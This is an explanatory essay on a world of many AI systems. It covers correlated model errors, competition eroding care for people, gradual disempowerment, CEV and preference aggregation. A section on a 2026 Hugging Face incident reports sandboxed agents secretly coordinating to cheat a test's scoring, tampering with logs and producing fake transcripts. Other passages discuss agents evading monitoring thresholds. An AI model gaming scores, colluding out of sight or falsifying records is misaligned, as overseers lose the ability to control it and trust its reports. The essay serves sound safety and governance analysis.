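### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The voices in one model have all learned from the same data, so they may all make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, suggests that using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to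 share more errors, even when they had different designs and makers.

When models share errors, a vote among them can pick the wrong answer. Suppose five models answer a question with four options, and three of them get it wrong. If those three choose randomly among the wrong answers, they all agree only one time in nine. Otherwise the correct answer wins or ties for first place. If the three share a misconception, the wrong answer wins by three votes to two.

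A second study from 2025, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. When one model graded another's answers, it tended to favour models that made similar mistakes, which is a problem for any plan to have AIs check one another. The likely causes are that companies train on much of the same text, use similar methods and sometimes train one model on another's output, though it is unclear how much each contributes.

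Mixing models can also hurt performance, because the added models may be weaker. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on finding information on the web. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. This is a weak test of diversity because it covers so few teams and only one kind of task, but it illustrates that a different opinion helps only if it is right often enough.

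When a question has no right answer, similarity between AI systems causes a different kind of loss. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave many models open-ended requests and found that each model repeated itself and that different models often gave very similar replies. When asked for a metaphor about time, models from competing companies mostly wrote that time is a river or a weaver. Someone who consults five AI systems before choosing a career or a child's name may get something much closer to one opinion than to five.

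## What competition among many AIs does to human welfare

Even if rival AI systems give much the same advice, their owners may use them to take customers, land or votes from one another. Supporters of a plural world expect this rivalry to protect people, because no owner and no AI could rule alone. Pessimists expect it to wear away whatever care for people the systems start with. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

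1. AI systems differ in their goals, abilities and limits.
2. Companies, governments and the AIs themselves copy the systems that gain the most resources.
3. Caring for people uses resources that a system could otherwise spend on growth.
4. Systems that care less for people will therefore control a growing share of the world.

Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined minds handing over more and more of their functions to specialised programs, until the economy is still busy but nobody is left to enjoy anything. He thought that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits give an advantage.

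Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection applies to AI agents. It can happen without genes, wherever variants differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions, because companies adapt old models into new ones and imitate whatever sells. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also profit from breaking the law, so it will tend to earn more. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually take minutes, compared with decades for humans.

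The second agent has no such advantage if the police usually catch it. Hendrycks also uses "selfish" so broadly that an AI that takes over a job and leaves a person unemployed is often behaving selfishly, whatever anyone intended. This broad definition makes it easier to show that selfish AIs will spread, but harder to conclude that people will be worse off. People also do much of the selecting. They turned wolves into dogs partly by keeping the friendly ones, and buyers could similarly favour trustworthy AIs if they could recognise them. But Hendrycks points out that an AI can also spread by only appearing useful.

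### Two populations that grow at different rates

Suppose two populations of AIs and people each start with half the world's resources. The first spends 4 per cent of its resources on people each year and grows at 10 per cent. The second spends 5 per cent on people and grows at 9 per cent. After t years, the first holds this share of the total:

1.10^t / (1.10^t + 1.09^t)

That is about 71 per cent after 100 years and 99 per cent after 500. Nobody in either population has become less caring, but average spending on people has fallen from 4.5 per cent to about 4.3 per cent and then to almost exactly 4 per cent. It won't fall further unless a population that spends less enters the competition. The pessimistic argument therefore depends on a steady supply of less caring variants as well as on competition among them.

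The second population can also grow richer while its share falls. After 100 years it has about 5,500 times its original resources, and it may be living very well. The loss becomes serious if both populations need something that can't grow, such as land. If they divide the land in proportion to their wealth, the second population's part shrinks from a half to 29 per cent after 100 years and 1 per cent after 500. Growth would have to meet some limit of this kind, because 500 years at 10 per cent would multiply resources by about 5 × 10^20.

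The third premise may also be false. A population that keeps its workers healthy and educated can grow faster than one that neglects them. Spending on people slows growth only when it exceeds what they contribute.

### How law, taxes and ownership could change the result

A law could require both populations to spend 5 per cent on people, and both would then grow at 9 per cent a year. If a group with 1 per cent of all resources evaded the law and grew at 10 per cent, it would take about 500 years to reach half the total, so the authorities would have plenty of time to notice. If it grew at 30 per cent, it would take only about 26 years.

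A tax could achieve the same result without telling anyone how to spend money. If the first population paid about 0.9 per cent of its holdings in tax each year, it would grow no faster than the second. If the second population received the revenue, about 0.45 per cent would be enough. These taxes are small, but somebody has to impose them while the second population still has some power. If it held only 1 per cent of the world's resources, it could probably do no more than ask for charity.

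If people owned shares in the fast-growing AI population, its success would make them richer, but they would need to spend some of their returns on living. Suppose a family and an AI that owns itself start with equal investments that return 10 per cent a year. The AI reinvests everything, while the family spends a fifth of its returns, so its wealth grows at 8 per cent. After a century the family has about 2,200 times its original wealth but only 16 per cent as much as the AI. Property rights can also weaken when their holders stop mattering to the economy. Beren Millidge gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

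### Why economies and states might stop serving people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why economies, states and cultures might lose their incentive to serve people. They think these systems serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because the systems can't work without human labour and thought. AI could remove that dependence. People might then lose their influence even if no AI ever rebelled and each one did what its user asked.

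The economy depends on people as workers and as consumers who spend their wages. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of output. A woman can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she mostly gets that money by working. If AIs do the work more cheaply, she loses her wages, and companies have less reason to supply what she wants. Companies can still sell to one another, so the economy might keep growing as it built more and more computing infrastructure for purposes that no person had chosen.

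Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but have less and less say, like the second population after its first century. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. For example, a family whose income doubled while farmland became five times as expensive could afford only 40 per cent as much land as before. The family might worry about food even if it had unlimited entertainment.

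States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. This gives rulers a reason to build schools that train skilled taxpayers, and a reason not to antagonise soldiers' families. Some states that live on oil revenue, known as rentier states, are less responsive to their citizens because they need them less. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state with automated police and funding from taxes on AI companies would be similarly unresponsive. Governments might automate anyway, because a country that kept slower human officials could fall behind its rivals.

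Culture has had a similar limit on the harm it can do, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AIs can sustain and spread an ideology, it can survive without living followers.

The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would give the state leverage over people, because they would come to depend on it for their living just as it stopped depending on them.

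This reply is too pessimistic about some states. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in many democracies do no paid work, yet governments treat them generously because they vote. But Norway still needs its workers, and pensioners have working children who would object if the government abandoned them, so neither example shows what a government would do if it needed almost nobody.

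*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI advances without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, sabotage or a collapse in sales, any of which might slow AI down. That would give people some leverage, although a slump bad enough to stop the data centres would hurt them too.

Estimates of how likely the whole process is are guesswork. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate, not derived from a model, is a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually give up control to general AI in a way that leads to extinction. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process is easier to accept.

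Competition pushes companies and states to replace people, but it explains only half of this argument, because a singleton with obedient machines wouldn't need people either. With no rivals, a singleton could be generous without being punished for it, so it would escape the pressure that shrank the second population's share. But since it wouldn't need workers or soldiers, it could also be cruel without consequence, and people's welfare would depend entirely on its goals.

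### Rivals that check one another

Optimists think many AIs would restrain one another. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, compares one ruling AI with several competing ones in three situations:

- If all the AIs are indifferent or hostile to people, a single ruler can exterminate humanity whenever it likes. Among several, an AI might protect people because their extinction would help its rivals more than itself. Wu cites a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and a fisherman catches both.
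- If all the AIs mean well, one may still misunderstand what people want, for example by drugging everyone to make them happy. Other AIs could stop it and repair the damage.
- If some AIs support people and others don't, people can join the friendly ones.

Wu concludes that several AIs would be better for people in every case. But this conclusion rests largely on his definition of multi-AI competition, under which no AI can destroy or control the others. The effects of rival AIs also cancel out only when they push in opposite directions. If ten AIs each take 5 per cent of a river to cool their data centres, the farmers downstream lose half their water, even if the AIs are rivals. People can also form an alliance only if they have something to offer.

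Naam (2026) makes a more practical case in *Plural AI*. He wants millions of people to have access to AI from competing companies and to models that anyone can download and run. Then no single company's mistakes or refusals would affect everybody, and people could use one company's AI to check another's. He compares AI to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI insisted on controlling the presses because they could spread serious evils, and within a few decades Martin Luther had used them to break the Church's monopoly. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and he fears concentrated power more than misuse.

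The printing press is a good comparison for AI that helps people learn and argue, but a poor one for AI that can act by itself, because pamphlets could not copy themselves. Naam says he would change his mind if he thought an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. His disagreement with people who want tight control is thus largely about what AI can do, and only partly about politics.

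Even where checking works, people need some bargaining power to benefit from it. Suppose two AIs hold 48 and 47 per cent of the world's power, people hold 5 per cent, and any coalition with more than half gets its way. Either AI can win by allying with people, so people have as much bargaining power as either AI. If one AI grows to 51 per cent, it no longer needs an ally, and people lose all of that power. People also lose it if the two AIs find it easier to deal with each other, perhaps because they can inspect each other's code and people can't offer anything similar.

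### The balance of attack and defence

Spreading powerful AI widely gives tools to both defenders and attackers, so its effect depends on which gains more. Naam thinks defenders have the long-term advantage in computer security, but he expects break-ins to get worse at first because attackers adopt new tools faster.

An example supports the long-term part of his view. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws. The hospital's AI has a 90 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one, and an attacker's AI then has the same chance of finding each flaw that remains. The attacker can expect to find about nine. If both AIs improve to 99.9 per cent, the attacker has only about a one in ten chance of finding any, because the hospital searched first. But if the hospital takes a month to install the fixes, the attacker can use almost all 100 flaws in the meantime.

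The example assumes that the two AIs miss different flaws. If the attacker and the hospital use the same model, the attacker may miss the same flaws that the hospital missed. Shared blind spots make a vote among AIs less reliable, but here they would help the hospital until somebody attacked with a different model.

Defence is much harder when nobody can repair the target's weaknesses before an attack. Engineers can update a hospital's software overnight, but doctors can't make everyone immune to an engineered virus before someone releases it. Even if scientists designed a vaccine in days, producing it and vaccinating people would still take time. Wide access therefore makes more sense for AI that finds software flaws than for AI that designs viruses. A company could offer the first ability widely and restrict the second if it could separate them within one general model.

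### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence about whether AIs will check one another. OpenAI had put the agents involved in separate sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

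According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test scored them. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. Some also tried to tamper with the logs.

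Running the 1,200 agents separately evidently didn't keep them independent. They found a way to communicate and a common purpose, although nobody had asked them to work as a team. An overseer who had treated each agent as an independent safeguard would have been badly wrong.

Roughly 500 agents didn't join the attack. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong's page about the investigation. That is mildly encouraging, but the attack still continued for days. An agent that notices wrongdoing can act as a check only if it tells somebody who can intervene.

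The incident is weak evidence about agents from different makers, because these agents came from one company and faced the same test, which gave them a shared interest in beating it. A rival company's agent might have had different habits, and its owner might have rewarded it for exposing the others. But rivals can also share an interest. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating, by watching the market. Shops with different owners could all profit from this at their customers' expense. A more direct test of mutual checking would put agents from several companies in one environment, reward some for cheating together and others for reporting it, and count how often the reports came first.

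The investigation also shows how hard it can be to check afterwards what AIs did. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake, so an overseer who relied on the agents' own records could have been misled. A commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms for access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of the causes of such incidents, and that these investigations could take weeks or months. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. There may be others, but it would be unwise to count on another that does so little lasting damage.

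### Rules for a society of agents

If rivalry alone won't make AIs restrain one another, institutions might. Courts keep working as judges and lawyers change because each role limits what its holder may do. Even a very clever prosecutor can accuse but not convict. Tomašev and colleagues, who think general intelligence may first emerge from a network of agents, want similar roles for AIs. An agent might register as a data analyst, and the system would let it read certain databases but not run code or make payments. No one would need to understand the agent's goals, but the system would have to block every way around the role.

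Roles are one part of a larger scheme with four layers of protection.

| Layer | What it covers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | The rules under which agents deal with one another | Verified owners, limited roles, deposits, automatic halts |
| Agent safety | What each agent must satisfy before it may take part | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable off switch, its own sandbox |
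| Monitoring | What overseers watch for while the market runs | Warning signs of collusion, trained human inspectors, constant test attacks |
| Regulation | The law outside the market | Liability, insurance, limits on monopoly, international standards |

The first layer addresses the pessimists' argument that careful agents lose. Suppose a safe agent costs €110 for a job and a careless one costs €100, but the careless one has a 1 per cent chance of doing €5,000 of damage. The expected damage is €50, so the careless agent costs society €150. If the customer bears only a tenth of the damage, his expected cost is €105, and he hires the careless agent. A tax of €45 on the careless agent, equal to the expected harm to everyone else, would make the safe one cheaper for him. Tomašev and colleagues propose taxes of this kind, along with safety certificates, but they admit that it isn't always possible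 to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

Under a deposit scheme, an agent would pay a deposit before it took on dangerous work and lose it if an overseer found that it had behaved badly. Like the fine for racing, the deposit has to be larger if overseers miss many offenders. If an agent gains €10,000 by cheating undetected and overseers catch one cheat in ten, the deposit must exceed €90,000 to deter cheating, which could exclude small honest businesses.

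The market might also halt automatically if agents suddenly exchanged far more messages than usual. Clever agents may learn to stay just below the threshold that triggers a halt, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping the thresholds secret and changing them. Automatic halts would work on messages sent through the market's own channels, but the agents in July had created their own channel. Tamper-proof logs would have been more directly useful, since some of those agents tried to alter the records.

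Tomašev and colleagues also want people to approve actions with consequences outside the market. If agents proposed a million such actions a day and each took a minute to check, the work would require more than 2,000 people full time. The researchers accept that human approval could become impractical at high volumes, and that capable agents might try to overwhelm or manipulate the people giving it.

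Several imperfect layers can give good protection if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers has a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous event, and the failures are independent, all four will miss it only once in 10,000 times. But if there is also a one in 100 chance that something disables every layer at once, the chance of complete failure rises to about one in 100, and improving any single layer will hardly reduce it.

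### Who would enforce the rules

The most likely cause of every layer failing at once is the capture of whoever runs them. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their market needs some central enforcement to register agents, collect taxes and halt trading. Powerful companies, politicians or the agents themselves could take over that centre and use it against everyone else. A society of many AIs would therefore still contain an authority over all of them. Like the enforcer in the race between two developers, this authority might have narrow powers, but it would need to be strong enough to overrule the largest participant.

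One way to avoid a single enforcer is to license private auditors and insurers, who would compete to certify agents against public standards. An insurer that pays for the damage has a much stronger reason to inspect carefully than an auditor paid by the company it inspects. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, rating agencies paid by the issuers of mortgage securities gave excellent ratings to very bad ones. The insurer's incentive also fails for the worst disasters, because no insurer could pay for them and few customers would survive to file claims.

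Governments could instead divide the work among separate bodies, as they might with the enforcer in the race. These bodies would be much less independent if they all relied on the same company's AI to read the evidence.

Competition between countries can also undermine national enforcement. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI to protect their people's influence, the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. They therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate. Their more lasting proposals include AI delegates that represent people's interests at machine speed, and regular measurements of how many important decisions people still make. A delegate could help a citizen keep up with laws and negotiations that she has no time to follow, but she would need some way to tell whether it was still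 representing her.

All these institutions depend on people being able to make a government or a company obey rules that cost it money. People can do this now because they pay taxes, work and serve in armies, and can refuse to. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that power will decline as AI improves, so protections that people could win fairly easily now may be impossible to win by the time they are badly needed.

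## Whether people share goals, and who decides what is good for them

Even if people keep enough power to make AI serve them, they still have to decide what to ask it for. In the pandemic, some parents want schools open at almost any risk, while some nurses want them shut until the last infection. They might agree if they knew more and thought longer, in which case an AI could work out what they would agree on and act on it. If they would never agree, an AI could at best help them live together despite disagreeing.

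### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known plan for finding a common answer is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for would not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better.

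Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to work out what people would wish for if they changed in four ways:

- They knew more. Fred would then ask for box B.
- They thought faster. With another week to think, somebody might find a much simpler way to get what he wants.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill a man called Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Helping with the murder would not serve his volition.
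- They had grown up further together. The system would imagine Fred after years of living and arguing with other people, because nobody develops alone in a cell.

The system would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive and act where the results agree. Its programmers would get no extra votes. Yudkowsky asked himself what he would advise terrorists who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared making a mistake. He would tell them to distrust their present beliefs and include all of humanity. They would give him the same advice, so he thought he should follow it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) presents the plan as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into a machine.

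People's volitions might still conflict, and Yudkowsky didn't want a simple majority to decide. A strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60 per cent. Stopping something would take less agreement than starting it, especially when people today couldn't understand the reasons. If our distant future selves treasured cheesecake for some incomprehensible reason, the system should probably stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't make them eat more. Where volitions stayed scattered, it would leave the choice open. If the calculation became too chaotic, it would call a programmer or shut down. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent.

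Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this within the same essay. He came to see CEV as only a starting procedure, whose main purpose is to determine what should replace it. He worried that a built-in demand for compromise would make a bad start hard to correct, so he thought a strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the whole system. That makes the programmers' mistakes easier to fix, but it also lets one calculation remove every other safeguard. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

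### Whether better-informed people would agree

CEV can achieve much only if people would agree about important things after learning and thinking more. They needn't agree about everything, and Yudkowsky himself thought it unlikely that everyone would arrive at a single moral theory.

There are good reasons to expect some agreement. Parents and nurses may disagree about schools because they have different beliefs about how often children infect their grandparents, and a good study could settle that. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning, or from impulses that people would rather not have. Yudkowsky also argued that hatred cancels out, because Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things. Goodwill adds up, he argued, because people who share Gandhi's love for everyone want much the same thing.

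But hatred doesn't always cancel out. If three of four equal groups hate the fourth, three-quarters of the population agree about whom to harm. Yudkowsky admitted that a selfish 80 per cent of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent, or to let anybody with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to prevent this by building rights into the system, because he expected to get at least three wrong if he listed ten. Instead, he suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the result and decide only whether to switch the system off. This judge would need extraordinary wisdom, since even a good future would contain things that shock someone from the present.

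People may also start from values that no fact can change. A devout woman and an atheist could know the same medical facts and still disagree about whether a dying man may ask for help to die. The order in which people learn things may matter too. If a student becomes a utilitarian when she reads Bentham before Kant, but not when she reads Kant first, there is no single answer to what she would think if she knew more.

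Nobody can observe perfectly informed people, so the premise is very hard to test. The system's conclusions would be just as hard to check. If a superintelligence announced that humanity would, on reflection, want to abolish private property, people could not easily tell whether it was right.

### Designing for disagreement that never ends

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, want to do without what they call the axiom of rational convergence (*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, 2025). This is the premise that rational agents with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would come to agree on one ethics. The researchers compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians replaced to get different geometries that are just as consistent. They think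 one can likewise build a theory of AI safety on the assumption that people will disagree indefinitely.

On this assumption, the task is to stop disagreements from tearing a society apart, and an AI fails when its behaviour doesn't suit its setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps comedians and unacceptable from one that helps people fix their printers. Leibo and colleagues call this the appropriateness framework.

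Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles, which a hospice could apply to an assistant that talks with patients. Contextual grounding means the assistant knows whether it is talking to a patient, a daughter or a nurse. Community customisation lets a Catholic hospice and a secular one each decide how the assistant discusses death. Continual adaptation means the assistant changes in response to praise and criticism from patients and staff. Polycentric governance divides decisions about the assistant among the patient, the hospice, the software company and the regulator. Such an assistant would need a lot of private information, so they also call for strong privacy protections, such as processing data on the user's own device.

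Leibo and colleagues' main evidence is that many disagreements survive more education, information and time to think, though they allow that better information can resolve some. This is a good reason to expect disagreement for decades, but real educated people are nothing like the improved people Yudkowsky had in mind. Leibo and colleagues also doubt that questions of fact are very different from questions of value, because communities disagree about what counts as good evidence. That seems wrong for many practical questions. For example, a vaccine works equally well whether a community trusts clinical trials or its elders.

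The two proposals overlap, since Yudkowsky also wanted to leave many choices open. They differ most over views that people hold now but would later be ashamed of. In 1800, a system that followed the norms of Virginia's slave-owners would have accepted slavery. A system that went by what those slave-owners would think if they knew more, and gave the slaves' wishes equal weight, might well have opposed it.

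### Oppressive communities and global decisions

Suppose a town's leaders set up its school's AI tutor to teach mathematics to boys and only housekeeping to girls, and nearly every adult in the town approves. Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes" and say communities may shape their AI only within the limits of the wider society. One of their examples of how societies hold together is the US government's enforcement of desegregation after the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*, when an outside authority forced communities to obey a ruling that many of their members hated.

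Polycentric governance helps the girls because it gives them someone else to appeal to. But somebody must decide which customs are bad enough to override, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that even minimal ethical rules carry the assumptions of a particular culture. A fairly modest rule would let anyone leave, but a girl could use that right only if she knew that other schools existed, and the tutor might never mention them. A law requiring every tutor to tell its pupils about life elsewhere would protect her, but it would also impose an outside value on the town. The law seems worth having, even though the patchwork would then depend on some values that not everyone in it shares.

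Other problems can't be solved locally. If some governments want to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and others fear losing their monsoon, they can't each choose their own climate. Even when countries want the same thing, joint action is hard to start and to sustain. Leibo and colleagues think AI safety researchers have neglected both difficulties.

Suppose ten countries could build a network that detects engineered viruses, but it works only if at least seven join. Joining costs 1, and a working network is worth 3 to every country, including those that stay out. A country that expects nobody else to join would lose 1 by joining, so the network may never start. If all ten join, any one could leave and get 3 instead of 2. Once only seven remain, nobody gains by leaving, because the network would stop working. But every member would still rather be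 one of the three outside. An institution could collect the money from all ten countries, but it would then have authority over all of them on that one question, like the narrow enforcer in the race between AI developers.

### Why adding up preferences doesn't settle the matter

An AI could instead try to combine the preferences people actually have. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three policies for the pandemic. Policy A closes the schools, B closes the ports and C closes neither.

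| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-home workers | A | B | C |
| Parents | B | C | A |
| Grain merchants | C | A | B |

Care-home workers and merchants prefer A to B. Care-home workers and parents prefer B to C. Parents and merchants prefer C to A. Each group's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. An official who holds the vote in two rounds can pick the winner by choosing which two options meet first. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, the final winner is A, and if C meets A first, it is B.

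If each group were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a circle would occur in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6 per cent. Circles can't occur if everyone judges the options along one scale, such as how many days schools stay shut, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Choices between schooling, trade and health often don't fit on one scale.

A cleverer voting rule won't solve the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He set three conditions:

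- The rule works for any rankings people may have, and the collective ranking never runs in a circle.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.

Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all three conditions make one person a dictator, whose preference between any two options always prevails. Point scoring, for example, breaks the last condition. Suppose five ministers each give 2 points to their favourite policy, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Three rank the policies A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If those two then move C below A, A beats B by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their order of A and B.

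The theorem applies to a superintelligence as much as to a parliament, because no amount of calculation can overcome it. A superintelligence could do better by learning things that rankings leave out, such as how strongly people feel. Suppose each group gives its first choice 10 points, its second 5 and its third 0, so every policy totals 15. If parents feel twice as strongly as the others, their points count double and B wins with 25. But somebody has to decide what it means for a parent to feel twice as strongly as a merchant. CEV needs the same comparison, since Yudkowsky wanted strong wishes to count for more.

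A superintelligence might also invent a fourth policy that all three groups prefer, such as quick daily tests that let schools and ports stay open safely. Such a policy could be more useful than any voting rule, but some conflicts have no solution that everyone prefers.

### Moral parliaments and bargaining

Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a moral parliament for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely that person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. An AI could simulate a similar parliament with seats for groups of people rather than theories.

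A party with 60 of the 100 seats would normally have no need to bargain. Bostrom therefore suggested that the delegates act as if a lottery decided each question, with each side's chance equal to its share of the votes. Suppose the larger party values winning a vote on schools at 5 and a vote on farm animals at 1, while a party with 40 seats values them at 1 and 5. In the lottery, the larger party can expect 0.6 × (5 + 1) = 3.6 and the smaller one 0.4 × (1 + 5) = 2.4. If they agree that the larger party decides about schools and the smaller one about animals, each gets 5. Bargaining gives minorities influence over what matters most to them. But somebody still has to allot the seats, and parties with cruel aims can also gain influence by trading votes.

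Bargaining theory does not require comparing how strongly different people feel. The mathematician John Nash published a solution in 1950 in which the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Suppose two groups divide €100, and each euro is worth the same to a group however many it already has. If neither group gets anything without a deal, they take €50 each. If one could get €40 on its own and the other nothing, the first gets €70, because (70 − 40) × 30 is the largest possible product. A group therefore gets more if it would do better without a deal. If AI makes human work unnecessary, people will have less to fall back on, and a perfectly rational bargain could leave them with very little.

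### Shared rules without shared goals

People can follow common rules without sharing goals. Two drivers with different destinations both stop at a red light, and political opponents follow the same procedures in a legislature. Leibo and colleagues point out that people obey rules they dislike for several reasons, including respect for the process, self-interest, habit and fear of punishment.

People are also likely to agree about avoiding disasters. A monk and a property developer want different things from the next fifty years, but an engineered virus that killed everyone would ruin both their plans. People may agree less when protection requires sacrifices, such as closing half the world's biology laboratories. Some cultures also put sacred values above survival. Voting procedures aren't neutral either, since the order of the votes can decide whether schools or ports close.

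CEV might itself lead to shared rules. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would want a small set of background rules, simple enough for everyone to learn, and wouldn't want a machine to arrange the details of individual lives. These rules would work more like laws of nature than like legislation. One present rule he would like to change is that people age and die. Communities with very different ideas of a good life could live under such rules. Communities that had negotiated the rules themselves would also know what each rule was for and could renegotiate any that turned out badly.

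### Whether a machine that knows better may act on it

Human beings often treat strangers and animals terribly, so people might want powerful machines to behave better than humans do. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold see two problems with this. People would have to tell the machines what to aim for, but people are confused and divided about that. And if the machines succeeded, people might lose some of their freedom, including the freedom to favour their own group. Losing the freedom to do wrong can be progress, as it was when countries abolished slavery. But Price and Vold worry about life in a "well-curated moral zoo", with fences that people don't notice.

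One example is an AI that allocates resources in a health service. It might be fairer and more efficient than doctors, but senior doctors would lose some discretion. That loss is fairly easy to accept, because the doctors' decisions mostly affect other people. Paternalism, or overriding someone's choice for her own good, is harder to justify. Suppose a woman of sixty wants to climb a dangerous mountain, and a superintelligence correctly puts her chance of dying at one in ten. If it also knows what would be best for her, may it cancel her flight?

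A hedonist would compare the pleasure the climber can expect if she goes with what she can expect if she stays home, counting any resentment at the interference. If she would be happier at home, then for the hedonist, cancelling the flight is good for her. It might be even better for her if the system hid what it had done or gave her a drug that made her content. Many people see this conclusion as a strong reason to reject hedonism.

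On the preference theory, it matters whether she knows the risk. If she thinks the mountain is safe, she is like Fred with the wrong box. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that one may stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If she understands the danger and still wants to go, cancelling the flight frustrates an informed preference. She may also want to make the decision herself, whatever happens. But a system that aims only to satisfy preferences could talk her into wanting an easier holiday, so the theory needs some rule against manipulation.

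If an objective list of good things includes autonomy, cancelling her flight takes something valuable from her, though many more years of knowledge and friendship could outweigh that loss. If the list doesn't include autonomy, her informed refusal matters little by itself.

None of these theories settles whether the system may act, because what is good for her is a separate question from what others may do to her. A hedonist can think the climb is bad for her and that nobody has a right to stop it. He might also support a general rule against interference because people and machines with that much power make mistakes and abuse it. Yudkowsky thought a helpful person must accept Fred's decision if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He allowed a superintelligence more freedom to go against Fred's decision, because a genie that warned Fred and then granted a fatal wish would seem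 to Yudkowsky little better than a murderer.

A superintelligence's mistakes could do far more damage than a friend's, because it might apply the same wrong idea of a good life to everybody. With competent adults, it seems safer to let it inform them, argue with them and suggest easier ways to reach their goals, and to let it use force only to protect other people.

### A superintelligence for each person

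Meta wants to give each person a superintelligence that serves their own aims. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, set out this plan in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) and defended it at length in August 2026. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as saying there is "no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". Knapp (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*, reports that Zuckerberg had called it "literally impossible" in late July to align one system with everyone at once.

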